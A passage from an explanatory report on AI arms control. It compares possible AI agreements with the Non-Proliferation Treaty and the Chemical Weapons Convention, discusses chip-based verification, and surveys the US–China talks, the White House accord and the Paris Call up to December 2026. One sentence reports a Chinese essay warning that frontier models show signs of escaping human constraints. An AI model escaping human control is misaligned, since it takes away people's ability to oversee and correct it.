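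*Proving the Negative* describes recent research that measured and reduced the unnecessary information revealed by monitoring in six limited tasks. This is useful progress, but Daley calls it conjecture that the technique would protect a whole monitoring system from a hostile state. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour a pause and so have reason to be optimistic, admit that several controls built into chips are not ready. One would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could secretly combine small clusters into a large one.

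Attestation also provides no information about chips that don't have it, so inspectors would still need to know where older chips were and whether China was making chips that never appeared on the list.

Daley wants scientists from both countries to start testing such systems before their governments negotiate. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent. It spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests, and negotiators later used those methods in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty has still not come into force, and AI researchers would have to work much faster than the group did.

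### What states got for giving up the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a much easier start because the two strongest countries both wanted it. Trager expects the few countries allowed to keep a weapon to enforce the ban on everyone else, since the ban protects their special position. He adds that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

The other countries had their own reasons for joining. Ireland, which neither had nor wanted nuclear weapons, campaigned for such a treaty at the United Nations from 1958. A small country without a bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either. The table lists the main benefits of joining and what an AI agreement might offer instead.

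| What states got from the treaty | A possible equivalent for AI | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours that also gave up the bomb | Neighbours that also accept limits | A hidden copy of a model is much easier to keep than a hidden bomb |
| For some, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally | Help against cyberattacks, and early repairs for software flaws | The country depends on its ally's AI |
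| Help with reactors and nuclear medicine | Cheap computing power and access to the best models | Open models already provide much of this |
| A promise of disarmament | Limits that also apply to the leading countries | Those countries may not keep the promise |

Access to AI is a weaker reward than access to reactors was. In 1970 a country that wanted a nuclear power station usually had to buy it from one of a few suppliers. Today a country can download a model that is only months behind the best, without promising anything. Computing power would be a better reward, because it is scarce and the supplier can withdraw it.

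Many countries came to see the nuclear bargain as unfair. India, which never joined, has called it nuclear apartheid. The treaty was due to last 25 years, which gave members without the bomb some leverage. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for new promises about disarmament. When those promises also disappointed them, a large group of countries negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

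An AI agreement led by the countries that already have the best models would attract the same complaint. Hatz describes a proposal, "NPT+", that would limit the spread of advanced AI but also set rules on how its owners may use it and require them to share the benefits. The rules on use matter most for fairness. Poorer countries have heard many promises to share benefits, and they would have more reason to trust an agreement that restricted the United States and China from the start.

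### Does agreement need mutual vulnerability?

A RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues attributes the NPT to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other. It contrasts the treaty with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve the American lead. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a similar shared idea of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint.

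The argument makes sense, although two cases are not much evidence and the NPT also succeeded because it required much less of the superpowers. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept limits, and its rival has a strong reason to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion from theory. They think an agreement can work only if a secret lead would be short and would not let the leading country eliminate a rival.

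In another chapter of the same collection, James Fearon gives some reason to think this condition holds. He argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. China could then fall behind in AI and still deter an invasion. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed this, they could treat losing the AI race as tolerable. Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also rely on data centres being vulnerable.

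The countries might also all come to fear losing control of AI, which would give even the country in the lead a reason to slow down. There are signs of this fear in China, where a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

### How far agreement had gone by December 2026

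The United States and China had agreed on very little by November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches missiles by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Nobody checks whether people control these decisions in either country, and checking would mean examining some of their most secret systems.

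American and Chinese officials held talks in July 2026 but have not announced anything like Daley's duty to declare training runs. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between the American government and companies, not between countries. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies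 will choose and pay the auditors themselves. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors to check them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security covers more countries but requires less. Six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

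Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call is not binding, and there is nothing to check yet. The timetable is also very ambitious, given that Ireland's campaign took ten years to produce the NPT and the US government told the Security Council in 2025 that it rejected central international control of AI.

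These agreements could still be useful. The alerts promised in Paris might help a company spot an attack that another company has already suffered, and auditors in the United States might develop methods that states could use in a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty either, but its members can prosecute a company that breaks the group's rules, whereas a company that ignores the Paris Call risks some bad publicity.

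### Companies in a system built for states

The NPT binds governments, which in 1968 owned or closely controlled most of the dangerous nuclear plants. But private companies build the leading AI models, and they can change international security by releasing one. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that they can do this faster than governments and international organisations can write rules.

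A treaty can still apply to companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best precedent, because governments that joined it had to open private chemical plants to international inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe explain that American chemical companies had good reason to support the treaty, because they might have lost $600 million a year in sales to member countries if the United States had stayed out.

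Vaynman and Volpe think AI companies might join a similar scheme for the same reason, or because governments would buy only from members. They also mention certified timber, for which some customers pay extra. This example is less convincing, since most people want a chatbot that is good at their work and would not pay more for one that a treaty had slowed down. Google and Meta do not seem to have lost any customers by staying out of the Paris Call.

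They propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies, whose members would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by giving it a digital watermark or running it on special chips and separate networks. They compare this to the Cold War, when the superpowers put nuclear missiles in underground silos and launched satellites from pads above ground, so that each could tell the other's missiles from its space rockets. But a dishonest government could leave off a watermark much more easily than it could disguise a missile silo. The cartel would also impose stricter rules on non-members than on members, which is the feature of the NPT that has caused the most resentment.

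Companies cannot easily solve the problem by themselves. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and no company can promise that its government won't build a secret model. Perry World House sees one advantage in private ownership, because companies already publish some of their standards and testing methods. Negotiators can refer to these in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme.

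Private ownership also makes inspection harder because companies have their own secrets to protect. In the late 1940s the American government owned its enrichment plants and could have ordered the staff to let inspectors in. To let inspectors into a private data centre, it would need a law and would have to persuade the owner that a Chinese inspector would not pass on what they learned to Chinese competitors.
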